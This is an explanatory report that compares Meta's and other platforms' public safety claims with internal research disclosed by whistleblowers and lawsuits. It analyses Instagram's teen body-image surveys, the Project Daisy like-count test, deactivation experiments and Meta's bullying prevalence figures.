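# Social media safety claims and the internal research that whistleblowers disclosed

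## The claims, the leaked documents and how to compare them

Large social media companies employ researchers who survey users and data scientists who count rule-breaking posts, but they keep most of the results internal. They also make public statements about how safe their platforms are, and for years outsiders had little evidence to check those statements against. That began to change in 2020, when employees started to disclose internal documents, which courts later started to unseal as well. Most of the material comes from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and was called Facebook until October 2021.

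The documents matter because outsiders can test so little for themselves. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager behind the largest leak, made this argument to the US Senate in *Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021). When tobacco companies marketed filtered cigarettes as safer, she said, scientists could examine the cigarettes and refute the claim, but nobody outside Facebook can do the same with a feed that the company assembles separately for each user. In a conversation published as *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), she predicted that opaque systems would run more and more of the economy, and that only insiders would know which questions to ask about them.

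### Internal research and public claims

"Integrity work" is the industry's name for reducing harmful content, fake accounts and abuse on a platform. Arturo Béjar ran much of this work at Facebook from 2009 to 2015. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Béjar, 2023) describes how his group stopped attacks and malicious behaviour, built secure systems and made the tools with which users report a problem or ask for help. User researchers instead ask people, often through surveys, what has happened to them on the service and how they felt about it.

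Integrity counts and user surveys can give very different pictures of the same platform, because the counts are usually based on the company's rules and the surveys on users' experiences. By 2015 Béjar's group knew that well over 90% of the issues people reported broke no company policy. In half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to an outsider. So a company can enforce its rules well while many of its users have bad experiences, and survey evidence of those experiences doesn't show that enforcement is poor.

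Companies make safety claims in testimony to Congress, transparency reports with enforcement statistics, statements to the press, social media posts, investor filings, earnings calls and replies to shareholder proposals. In March 2021, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress he did not believe the platform harmed children. On the night of Haugen's first television interview, Facebook's vice president of integrity, Guy Rosen, tweeted that the prevalence of hate speech on the platform was down to 0.05%, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*.

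The same statistic can appear in several kinds of company statements. Just Security, a law and policy site, traced Facebook's figure for detecting hate speech through Zuckerberg's testimony, the company's transparency reports and its calls with shareholders. In 2021 Facebook also cited the figure as one reason for rejecting a shareholder proposal to review its handling of false and divisive content.

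A claim's audience affects which law applies. A false statement to investors can break securities law if it is material, meaning it would matter to someone deciding whether to invest. Consumer protection law covers deception, meaning statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them.

### The disclosures from 2020 to 2026

Sophie Zhang was a data scientist on a Facebook team that removed fake engagement. In her spare time she looked for fake accounts that served politicians, and found them in countries including Honduras and Azerbaijan. Facebook fired her in 2020 for poor performance. She left a memo of nearly 8,000 words on the company's internal forum, and BuzzFeed published it that September over her objections, as she told Whistleblower Network News. She came forward by choice in April 2021, with documents that The Guardian used for five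 articles. Ortutay (2021) noted in *Facebook whistleblower* that Facebook did not dispute her facts but "fundamentally" disagreed with her account of its priorities.

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage. By her account, her contact with Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, began on the day in December 2020 when Facebook dissolved its Civic Integrity team. Over the following months she copied research reports, presentations and staff discussions, many unrelated to her job. Employees posted and commented on such material on Workplace, an office version of Facebook, and access was loose enough that she could open a slide deck Instagram's leaders had presented to Zuckerberg. She photographed the documents with her phone because downloads or screenshots were more likely to raise suspicion, her legal team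 explained in Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook*. She left the company in May 2021.

Published figures for the size of the leak vary. WBUR (2023) put it at 22,000 pages. A Harvard laboratory that received the material anonymously counted roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents, according to *FBarchive* from The Journalist's Resource, while Gizmodo reported more than 1,300 documents. The page and image counts are fairly close, as expected, since the images are photographs of a screen. The document counts may differ because Harvard had a smaller set, or because the two teams divided the material into documents differently.

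The material left Haugen's hands by three routes:

- The press. The Wall Street Journal began its series, the Facebook Files, in September 2021 and published eleven articles in the initial run.
- The regulator. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices what companies tell investors; federal law protects people who report to it from retaliation. The complaints alleged that Facebook had made material misstatements and omissions.
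- Congress. Her lawyers gave legislators redacted copies, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee on October 5, 2021.

Those redacted copies then reached more newsrooms. CNN (2021) reported that a consortium of 17 US news organisations read them, while Columbia Journalism Review's *A tale of two Facebook leaks* (2021) gives the number of outlets as 18. Their coverage is known as the Facebook Papers. Since October 2023, anyone with a free account has been able to search Harvard's collection.

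Peiter Zatko, whom Twitter had fired as head of security in January 2022, alleged that the company had misled its board, regulators and users about its security and about fake accounts. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that had also represented Haugen, sent his complaint to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice and Congress (Hendrix, 2022, *The Twitter Whistleblower Documents*). The Washington Post and CNN reported it on August 23, and Zatko had appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee by mid-September (Columbia Journalism Review, 2022).

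Béjar had returned to the company in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. Fortune (2023) noted that he emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about harm to teenagers on the same day that Haugen testified. The public did not learn of the email for two years. Government investigators then subpoenaed Béjar to testify about it, and he appeared before the Senate in November 2023.

In September 2025, current and former Meta researchers who had worked on virtual reality took documents to Congress. They alleged that company lawyers had restricted their research on children.

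By then lawsuits had also become a major source of documents. Families, school districts and state attorneys general were suing Meta and other platforms, and dozens of the early complaints drew heavily on Haugen's documents, according to the news site Context. If a suit survives long enough, it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant internal documents. The leak therefore helped start cases that could produce far more documents than Haugen had photographed. One filing, unsealed in November 2023, led a bipartisan group of senators to demand documents from Zuckerberg, as Senator Dick Durbin's office announced in *Durbin, Blumenthal, Bipartisan Group of Senators Demand Documents from Mark Zuckerberg* (2023). Courts released more filings between 2024 and 2026, and juries saw some of the material in 2026.

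### Four kinds of gap

The mismatches between public claims and internal findings vary in seriousness. They fall into four kinds, and the disclosures include an example of each.

- A claim that internal documents contradict. Facebook said it removed rule-breaking content whoever had posted it, while an internal report on XCheck, a programme for prominent accounts, put the share of their content that staff reviewed at under 10%.
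- A true figure that answers a different question. Facebook reported that it had found over 90% of the hate speech it identified before any user complained, while internal estimates put removals at 3–5% of all hate speech on the platform.
- A finding left out. Haugen's lawyers alleged that Facebook knew of people using its platforms to trade in domestic servants and did not tell investors.
- A question the company chose not to study. As late as September 2023, Béjar testified, a teenager had no way to mark an Instagram conversation as an unwanted sexual advance, so Instagram could not count such reports.

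These categories overlap. An omission starts to look like a contradiction when an executive gives a general assurance that the omitted finding would have undermined. A true but irrelevant figure can mislead more people than a false one, because the company can defend it as accurate.

The fourth kind is the hardest to prove, because a study that nobody ran leaves no results to leak. The evidence has to come from instructions, budgets, missing features or the testimony of people who wanted to do the work. A company can also have decent reasons for not running a study, such as cost or children's privacy. Béjar thinks the choice not to run one has large effects at Meta in particular, where targets and staffing follow the metrics: "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist."

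None of the four is automatically illegal. In Just Security's reading of the SEC complaints, Facebook's legal exposure would depend on whether the mismatches were both material and false, which is a narrower question than whether the public got a fair picture.

### Comparing a claim with a finding

A fair comparison needs the exact claim, who made it and when, and the same details for the finding. A figure in a researcher's slide deck does not show that the chief executive knew it. Zhang says she raised her discoveries with everyone up to a vice president, so her account is evidence that people up to that level knew, but not that anyone more senior did. Béjar emailed his figures to Zuckerberg on October 5, 2021, so the email cannot count against what Zuckerberg had told Congress that March. Instagram's earlier research on teenagers could, if he had seen it or his staff had taken it into account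 when preparing him.

The next step is to check whether the claim and the finding concern the same quantity, and many comparisons fail here. Hate speech is the standard example because three different statistics describe it. The proactive rate is the share of removed content that the company found before a user reported it. The removal rate is the share of all hate speech that the company takes down. Prevalence is the share of all content views that go to hate speech.

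Suppose users post 1,000 pieces of hate speech in a month. The company removes 40 of them, and its software found 38 of those before anyone complained. The proactive rate is 38/40, or 95%. The removal rate is 40/1,000, or 4%. If the 1,000 posts drew 5,000 of the platform's 10 million views, prevalence is 0.05%. All three numbers are correct for the same month. A listener who concludes from the 95% that the platform is almost free of hate speech has mistaken the proactive rate for the removal rate. Just Security, though critical of Facebook, conceded that the figures in this complaint were hard to compare because executives and researchers had framed them differently.

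The quality of the internal evidence varies a good deal. Some of Haugen's documents report experiments, such as one in which staff set up new test accounts and recorded what Facebook recommended to them. Others report surveys, rough estimates or a single employee's angry comment on a message board. A survey in which teenagers blame an app for their distress is good evidence of what they believe, but weaker evidence of what the app caused. Internal numbers also change. Béjar wrote in his email that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances on Instagram in the previous week, and the research team later revised the figure to 13%.

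The same number can be attached to different findings as people retell it. One of Haugen's complaints gives 13.5% as the share of teenage girls on Instagram who said the platform made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. Michigan Public's *The Facebook Papers*, an NPR report, gives the same percentage for British teenage girls who said such thoughts became more frequent after they joined. The two accounts differ in both the population and the question asked. The company's replies are also worth checking because they sometimes specify which group a percentage describes. Facebook said the figure on its most quoted slide, about body image, covered only girls who had already reported problems.

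### Who chose the documents

Zuckerberg answered Haugen's allegations with a 1,300-word statement suggesting that the documents were cherry-picked. They were, in the plain sense of the word, because Haugen could photograph only what she could open and thought worth the risk. Horwitz could not tell her what to take, but he says that he was "pushing" her, and she says that his questions showed her what the public wanted to know. They spent her last three weeks at the company working through as many of those questions as they could.

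Other people narrowed Haugen's selection further. Lawyers condensed the material into complaints, including a five-page one on children. The Journal had her permission to publish the documents in full but chose not to. Editors and senators then gave priority to American teenagers, although Haugen has since said she acted mainly because of the danger to people in poorer countries where Facebook is more or less the internet. Lawsuits also limit what the public sees, since plaintiffs quote the most damaging lines, companies withhold what they can as legally privileged, and judges decide what to unseal.

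The leaked documents are a selection, so nobody can use them to estimate what share of Meta's research was reassuring, or infer from a missing study that the company never ran one. But selection does not make a genuine document false. Meta holds the rest of the documents, so when it says that a slide is out of context, it can publish the context. It did so in part in 2021, when it released some of the Instagram research with its own annotations. A complaint about cherry-picking is more convincing when Meta releases further documents with it.

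Selection also affects comparisons between companies. Facebook wrote a great deal down and let its staff read it, and Zhang, who was very junior, recalls taking part in discussions with a vice president. A company that did less research, or restricted access to it, would have left less to leak and might look better as a result. According to Horwitz, Facebook was already becoming more guarded before Haugen left, so the record for later years depends more on what courts can compel companies to disclose.

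## Instagram's research on teenagers' body image and mental health

The most quoted line in Haugen's documents comes from an internal slide about Instagram: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The Wall Street Journal published it in September 2021 in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), which compared the company's research with its executives' public statements. Taken literally, the line is wrong, because researchers had asked only girls who already had a problem with their body image. But Facebook also had larger surveys without that flaw, and their results were about as bad. The company had shared none of this research with the lawmakers who asked for it.

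### What executives said in public

At a House hearing in March 2021, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers asked Zuckerberg whether he accepted a connection between social media and children's declining mental health. "I don't think that the research is conclusive on that," he replied, according to NPR's *Facebook Calls Links to Depression Inconclusive. These Researchers Disagree*. He added that the research he had seen suggested that using social apps to keep in touch with others can benefit mental health. When a member asked whether the company had studied its effects on children, he said he believed it had. McMorris Rodgers says her staff then asked for the research and the company declined to share any.

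In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the research he had seen suggested the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". In August, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn wrote to Zuckerberg to ask for Facebook's internal studies on young people's mental health. The company sent a six-page reply that included none of them. Facebook said it knew of no consensus on how much screen time was too much, and that it kept internal research confidential so staff could discuss it frankly.

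Zuckerberg probably knew of the findings before he testified. Wells and colleagues reported that top executives had reviewed the research on teenagers and that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it. The company shared less with the outsiders it consulted. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, has long argued that social media harms teenagers. When he visited headquarters in January 2020, Mosseri and his staff briefed him on their work against bullying and social pressure. Two internal studies of teenagers' mental health had circulated in the previous three months, but Haidt says nobody suggested to him that the company had research showing a problem.

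### The two studies from 2019

The "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive", shared internally in October 2019, drew on two-hour focus groups with 40 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in Los Angeles and London. Most were recruited because they had trouble with body image, self-esteem, low mood or loneliness. The report also drew on follow-up video sessions with eight of them and a separate survey of 2,503 teenage Instagram users in the United States and Britain.

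Most teenagers surveyed said Instagram was good for their mental health or made no difference, while about one in five said it made them feel worse about themselves. Teenagers who were unhappy with their lives gave more negative answers. The bleakest findings came from the focus groups, where, according to one slide, teenagers blamed Instagram "unprompted" for rising anxiety and depression. Facebook later published an extract from the interviewers' guide, which included a question about how social media could play a negative role in the life of someone with mental health struggles. Some of the teenagers may have raised the subject before anyone asked, but the question makes it hard to rely on the slide's description of their reaction as unprompted.

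The "one in three" slide comes from a different study, "Hard Life Moments", which researchers shared in November 2019. They surveyed 22,410 Instagram users aged 13 to over 65 in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Turkey and the United States. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the copy of the slides that the company released with its own comments, sets out how the questions worked:

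1. Each person answered six yes-or-no questions, drawn at random from a list of 22 difficult experiences. The questions asked whether the person had gone through the experience in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else.
2. Anyone who said yes to at least one was sent on to follow-up questions about one of those experiences.
3. The follow-up included whether Instagram had made the experience better or worse, or had no impact.

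Fewer than 150 teenage girls across the six countries reached the questions about body image and Instagram, because each step shrank the sample. A girl was asked only six of 22 questions, so she had roughly a one in four chance of being asked about body image. She then had to report a problem with it, and the software had to pick that problem over any others she had reported.

The table shows how teenage girls in this study answered the question about Instagram's role. The figures come from the company's published reply, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). For the last two rows, the reply gave only the "better" and "no impact" figures, so the "worse" figure is the remainder.

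| Problem the girl had already reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

### What the percentages refer to

The "one in three" figure is the 32.5% in the last row. It describes girls who had reported a body image problem in the past month. There were fewer than 150 of them, so the figure represents fewer than 50 girls. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points either way. This sample wasn't random, and nobody had adjusted it for who chose to answer.

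The slide's figure of one in three applies only to girls who reported body image problems, so the share of all teenage girls must be lower. *Research on Instagram and teens*, a set of summaries of the leaked studies by the campaign group Fairplay, says that more than half of all users in the survey reported such problems. If 60 out of 100 girls did, a third of them would be 20, and the slide's headline should have been closer to one in five. That would still be troubling for a product with millions of teenage users.

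The Journal's article opened its account of the research with a March 2020 presentation, which said that 32% of teenage girls felt Instagram added to their unhappiness when they already disliked their bodies. This is probably the same result as the "one in three" figure, drawn from the same few dozen girls. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, lists the 19 studies attached to Haugen's complaint about teenagers, and only two of them date from March 2020. One is a literature review, and the other used focus groups and diaries with 25 participants recruited partly for low self-esteem. Neither was a survey that could have produced a new percentage for teenage girls.

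The Journal reported that, of the teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram. These figures come from the October 2019 survey, in which researchers showed teenagers a list of feelings, asked which they had experienced in the past month, and then asked whether any of them had started on Instagram. The researchers left everyone who answered that none had out of the percentages, and Facebook estimated that this omission alone roughly doubled the results. Only 16 respondents in the two countries combined reported suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram.

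Those 16 people produce very different percentages depending on the comparison group:

- Out of all the teenagers surveyed, about 2,600 in the raw data, they are 0.6%. Facebook rounded this up to "about 1%".
- Out of all the teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, they are perhaps 3% in the United States and 6 or 7% in Britain, if halving the slide's figures is the right correction.
- Out of the teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts and also traced at least one bad feeling to Instagram, they are 6% and 13%.

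The Journal's sentence described the second group but used the numbers for the third. Fairplay dropped the conditions and wrote that 13% of British and 6% of American teens had said this. About 22 million American teenagers used Instagram every day, so a fraction of one percent could still mean tens of thousands of people. But Facebook was right that nobody can estimate a national rate from 16 answers to an emailed survey.

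Haugen's complaint to the SEC cites a figure of 13.5% for girls who said Instagram made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. This figure appears to be separate from the similar British one. It matches the fourth row of the table, so it describes girls who already had such thoughts. Fewer than 200 people of any age answered the survey's follow-up questions on that subject.

### The larger surveys of 2020 and 2021

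Facebook's later surveys were much larger and asked about comparison with other people, which the 2019 research had identified as a particular problem on Instagram. In April 2020, researchers reported on a survey of 36,000 teenagers in the United States, Britain and India. Thirty-seven percent of the girls said they often or very often felt worse about their appearance because of other people's Instagram posts. On average, teenagers reported negative comparison only "rarely" to "sometimes".

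In February 2021, a month before Zuckerberg's testimony, researchers presented a survey of 50,590 users in ten countries: Australia, Brazil, France, Germany, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea, Mexico and the United States. Among teenage girls, 48% said they often or always compared their appearance with others' on Instagram, versus 33% of all respondents. Thirty-seven percent of the girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all respondents, and 34% said they felt a lot of pressure or extreme pressure to look perfect.

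These percentages describe all the girls in the survey, so they don't have the flaw of the "one in three" slide. Two surveys with different samples also produced the same 37% figure. The February presentation also reported that 23% of all respondents often or always saw posts that made them feel better about their bodies. Many girls were unhappy with their looks for reasons unrelated to the app, and 32% felt bad about their appearance more generally.

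A follow-up in March 2021 linked the answers to what people saw. Fashion, beauty, relationships and images that emphasise women's bodies were among the topics most likely to make girls feel worse. Such topics made up about a quarter of what users saw and a third of what teenage girls saw. Teenage girls saw five posts from the most-followed accounts for every post from a friend. These findings were more useful to Instagram than the 2019 figures because the company controls what it recommends.

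### Facebook's reply

Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, published the company's reply on September 26, 2021. Three days later, the day before a Senate hearing, Facebook released the two 2019 slide decks with a comment on nearly every slide.

Raychoudhury argued that the Journal had presented a mostly favourable study as unfavourable. On 11 of the 12 problems in the "Hard Life Moments" slide, teenage girls who had the problem more often said that Instagram made it better than that it made it worse. Body image was the exception, though two thirds of the girls who struggled with it said that Instagram helped or made no difference. Boys more often answered "better" than "worse" on all 12. She added that the research had never measured cause and effect, and that staff used shorthand in their headlines because colleagues understood the research's limits.

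In its comments on the slides, Facebook called the causal wording of its own researchers' headline "myopic" and wrote that a subtitle might be "sensationalizing" the results. It said the method could not support causal claims or estimates of how common a problem was.

The company was right about the denominators, and the Journal's article would have been better if it had explained them. But the "11 of 12" argument has the same weakness as the claim it was meant to rebut. Both rely on what a small, unrepresentative group thought Instagram had done to them, so if the answers can't show that Instagram worsened girls' body image, they can't show that it eased their loneliness either.

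Raychoudhury's reply also left out the strongest evidence, the ten-country survey. The two decks that Facebook released were both from 2019. According to Fairplay, the Journal then published six of the studies, including that survey, to answer the charge of misrepresentation.

### What teenagers' own accounts can show

Some independent researchers thought the press had made far too much of the slides. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, told NPR in *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* that most teenagers will agree that social media is bad for them if asked, because they have heard it so often. She said that when researchers compare actual use with objective measures, they find "very little to no connection". Her own study of 2,100 adolescents found one exception, a small increase in behaviour problems. Marsden (2021), in *The Facebook Files on Instagram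 Harms*, called the leaked studies opinion polls and said they were not conclusive evidence.

Vicky Rideout, who has run many surveys of young people's media use, offered a comparison from a nationally representative study. In it, 43% of young respondents said social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, and 17% said it made them feel worse. Her sample was better than Facebook's, and she used a recognised depression scale. But both percentages are self-reported, so Odgers's objection applies to them too.

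Other academics saw a clearer link. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, told NPR that the correlation between social media use and depression was "pretty definitive". A correlation does not show whether heavy use makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers use social media more.

The reliability of a self-report depends on the question. A girl can't tell whether Instagram caused her depression, because she can't know how she would have felt without it. She can say much more reliably whether she often sees posts that make her feel bad about her body. The ten-country survey asked questions of the second kind, so it is reasonable evidence that over a third of the girls surveyed regularly had unpleasant experiences on Instagram, but weak evidence that the app made them ill.

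The scientific dispute doesn't settle whether Facebook should have disclosed the work. Its staff took the findings seriously. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* counts 70 recommendations in the 19 studies, such as suggesting fewer celebrities who mainly post about fashion and beauty. The company wrote in its own annotations that social comparison and body image were important issues for users and that the research was shaping its plans. Mosseri told the Journal he was "very proud" of the research, and that some of the problems might not be widespread but could have a huge impact on the people affected. Because the company was using the research to guide its product, doubts about the quality of the research were not a good reason to withhold it from a congressional committee, and the company could have attached any caveats it wanted.

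Facebook published some academic work on social comparison, including a 2020 paper. But in public, its executives preferred to cite studies from the Oxford Internet Institute that had found little correlation between social media use and depression. Andrew Przybylski, the lead researcher on those studies, was himself asking companies to open their data, and told the Journal, "We can't study the active ingredient."

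Zuckerberg's statement that the research was not conclusive was defensible, and arguably true of his own company's studies. It did not contradict their findings, but he and Facebook were wrong to leave things out, and the omission was serious. He mentioned the benefits of social apps to a committee that was asking about harm to children, and the company then refused to hand over surveys in which large numbers of girls had described feeling worse.

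### Project Daisy

In April 2019 Instagram announced a test that let users see like counts on their own posts but not on other people's. Staff called it Project Daisy. In an interview carried by WFAE (2019), Mosseri acknowledged that hiding likes might be bad for business but said he would still make such decisions if they kept people safe or were good for well-being. He said that November that the idea was to "depressurize Instagram", especially for young people.

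The main test of hiding like counts ran for six weeks from November 14, 2019 and covered 12% of Instagram's monthly users. Researchers surveyed people before it began, in the third week and in the seventh. The results for younger users appear in an appendix to *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*. By week seven, younger users whose like counts were hidden compared their likes with other people's less often (an average score of 2.44, against 2.64 in the control group) and cared a little less about the likes they received. They felt about as good as the control group when looking at their feed (3.51 against 3.52). A separate analysis found that hiding the counts reduced negative social comparison by about 2%.

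The change also reduced Instagram's revenue by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, and users clicked on fewer ads. Teenagers posted 2.7% fewer comments.

The Harvard paper credits Daisy, a feature that hid like counts, with positive effects on teenagers' well-being, but its tables don't support that. Researchers got the positive answers by asking whether hiding like counts would make Instagram better or worse for the respondent. People who had tried the feature liked the idea somewhat more, but this doesn't mean they felt better. Staff reported the result correctly to Zuckerberg in 2020, on a slide that said they had seen no movement in overall measures of well-being.

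In March 2020, the research team still leaned towards launching Daisy on Instagram. They called the decision "a judgment call" and cited the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics. Daisy didn't launch then. A later document set out two options, which were to go ahead with adjustments or to block Daisy because it missed commercial targets, including revenue. Executives preparing to discuss it with Zuckerberg wrote that press and parents would take a launch "as a strong positive indication that Instagram cares about its users".

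In May 2021 the company finally released hidden likes as an opt-in setting. Instagram (2021) explained that some people had found hiding likes beneficial and others annoying, "so we're giving you the choice". But Mosseri told reporters that hiding likes had changed how people felt much less than Instagram had expected, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*.

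So on the central question of whether Daisy made people feel better, the public heard roughly what Zuckerberg had heard. Platformer's account of the briefing omits the lost revenue and the hoped-for publicity, and parents might have judged the feature differently if they had known about both. The Harvard paper criticises the company for leaving the feature off by default, since many teenagers who might benefit would never turn it on. That criticism would be stronger if the test had found a larger benefit. Of the Instagram cases from this period, Daisy shows the smallest gap between what the company knew and what it said.

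### Causal evidence since the leak

To avoid the problem of self-diagnosis, researchers can take people off Instagram at random and compare them with people who stay. Academics and Meta researchers did this in 2020, in the largest experiment of its kind. They reported the results in April 2025 in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues).

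Researchers recruited 15,585 people who used Instagram for at least 15 minutes a day, along with 19,857 comparable Facebook users. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the US presidential election. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone experienced deactivating. Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

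Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.041 standard deviations, and leaving Facebook improved it by 0.060. The Instagram effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to between the 51st and 52nd. It is about 15% of the average benefit of psychological interventions such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

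For women aged 18 to 24, the improvement was 0.111, more than twice the estimate for any other group. This fits the concerns about Instagram and young women, but it is tentative because the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance and the differences between the age and gender groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The experiment has other limits. Every participant was an adult in the United States, so the results don't cover the 13- to 17-year-olds in the internal studies. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed it. Phone data showed that participants spent the time they saved on other apps, so the study compared Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, not with life offline. Participants also left Instagram individually while their friends stayed, so the results can't show what would happen if a whole school gave it up together.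 Eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, said in Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* that the effects were too small to matter. He says people might begin to notice a change at 0.41 standard deviations, ten times the Instagram result of 0.041. But the average would also be 0.041 if one user in ten improved by 0.41 and the other nine didn't change. The experiment can't distinguish that from a tiny improvement for everyone.

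Mosseri's phrase "quite small" therefore describes the average adult user fairly well, but it is much less informative about teenage girls with body image problems, the group his own researchers repeatedly singled out.

Other causal evidence suggests harm, though none of it isolates Instagram's effect on teenagers. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health, before the site had a news feed. Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, and shut it down after unfavourable results, according to court filings that Reuters (2025) reported.

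Haidt is now among those who consider the question settled. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue from seven lines of evidence that the damage is large enough to show up across whole populations. They have also catalogued 31 internal Meta studies made public through leaks and lawsuits, and they describe the catalogue in *Mountains of Evidence*, published on After Babel. The catalogue makes it harder to dismiss the 2019 slides as a few stray documents. But many of the studies are surveys of what users believe, and more such surveys don't remove the doubt about whether Instagram causes the harm. Allcott and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to measure the effect of Instagram specifically, but it excluded anyone under 18.

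## Instagram's survey of bad experiences and its published figures

In the summer of 2021, Instagram's researchers asked users about 22 kinds of bad experience, from bullying to app crashes. Just over half of the respondents had had at least one in the past week. That November, Meta published its first estimate of bullying on Instagram, which was 0.05–0.06% of post views. Both results can be right, because the survey counted people rather than views, and because Meta's rules allow much of what upsets its users. But Meta told the public that this type of published figure was the best guide to how safe its platforms were, and continued to do so after Arturo Béjar had explained the problem to its most senior executives.

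### How Meta measures prevalence

Meta publishes its enforcement statistics in the Community Standards Enforcement Report, which was quarterly for years and now comes out twice a year. The most prominent statistic is prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains how staff calculate it:

1. They take a sample of views from Facebook or Instagram. A view happens when a post appears on someone's screen, or when someone enlarges a photo or video. For some kinds of violation, staff sample more heavily in places where they expect to find more of it.
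2. Reviewers label the content in each sampled view as breaking the rules or not. Two people may check the same item, and a third settles any disagreement.
3. Staff divide the estimated number of rule-breaking views by the estimated total, and publish a range to reflect the uncertainty of sampling. If violations are too rare to estimate, they publish only an upper limit.

The measure is useful because it gives more weight to posts that more people saw, and it doesn't depend on users reporting anything. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) makes the same case, starting from the need for metrics that cover what users experienced as well as what they reported.

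The method behind Meta's published figures also has two limits that matter a great deal for Instagram. Staff don't sample private conversations on Messenger or Instagram Direct, and reviewers judge each post by Meta's rules, without asking the people who saw it whether it upset them.

### The bullying figures since 2021

Bullying is hard to measure by reviewing posts alone. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*, by Meta executives Davis and Bhattacharyya, gives the example of a sexual insult that one friend uses to greet another. From a stranger, the same words could be an attack, and a reviewer who sees only the post may not know which it is. Meta therefore counted only bullying that reviewers could recognise without extra information, such as a report from the target.

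On that basis, bullying and harassment made up 0.14–0.15% of views on Facebook and 0.05–0.06% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021. A year later, Meta (2022) reported 0.08% for Facebook and 0.04–0.05% for Instagram.

Facebook's bullying figure rose in early 2025, after Zuckerberg overhauled the company's content policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. It rose again in the third quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributes the second increase largely to new reviewer training that changed how samples were labelled. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes prevalence in the first half of 2026 as steady in most areas, except for nudity on Facebook and violent content on both platforms, so bullying presumably stayed close to its level at the end of 2025. Meta's *Bullying and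 Harassment* still limits the measure to cases that can be identified without a deeper understanding of context.

Reviewer training can change these figures a lot. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says it only "appeared to increase", because reviewers had changed how they labelled the samples. Small year-to-year changes in the bullying figure are therefore weak evidence that bullying on Instagram has become more or less common.

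### How the BEEF survey worked

Meta was already running the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS), which asked people on Facebook and Instagram whether they had come across problems such as bullying, nudity and false information in the past week. Béjar (2023) released parts of the company's guide to TRIPS in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*. In the guide, Meta acknowledges that users' ideas of harm can differ from the categories in its policies.

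TRIPS concentrated on experiences that broke the rules. The Instagram team that Béjar advised wanted to cover more than that, so it listed everything users complained about and called the list the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Researchers ran the BEEF survey in late June and early July 2021. A slide deck of the results, Meta (2024), became public as a court exhibit in January 2024. Almost 240,000 Instagram users took part, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary of the findings by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

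Each person answered questions about five of the 22 issues, chosen at random. For each issue, they could say it had happened in the last seven days, had happened longer ago, or hadn't happened. The middle option makes the weekly figure more accurate, because people who can't mention an older incident tend to report it as a recent one. Anyone who reported a recent problem then answered follow-up questions about one of their problems, including where on Instagram it happened, who was responsible and what the respondent did next.

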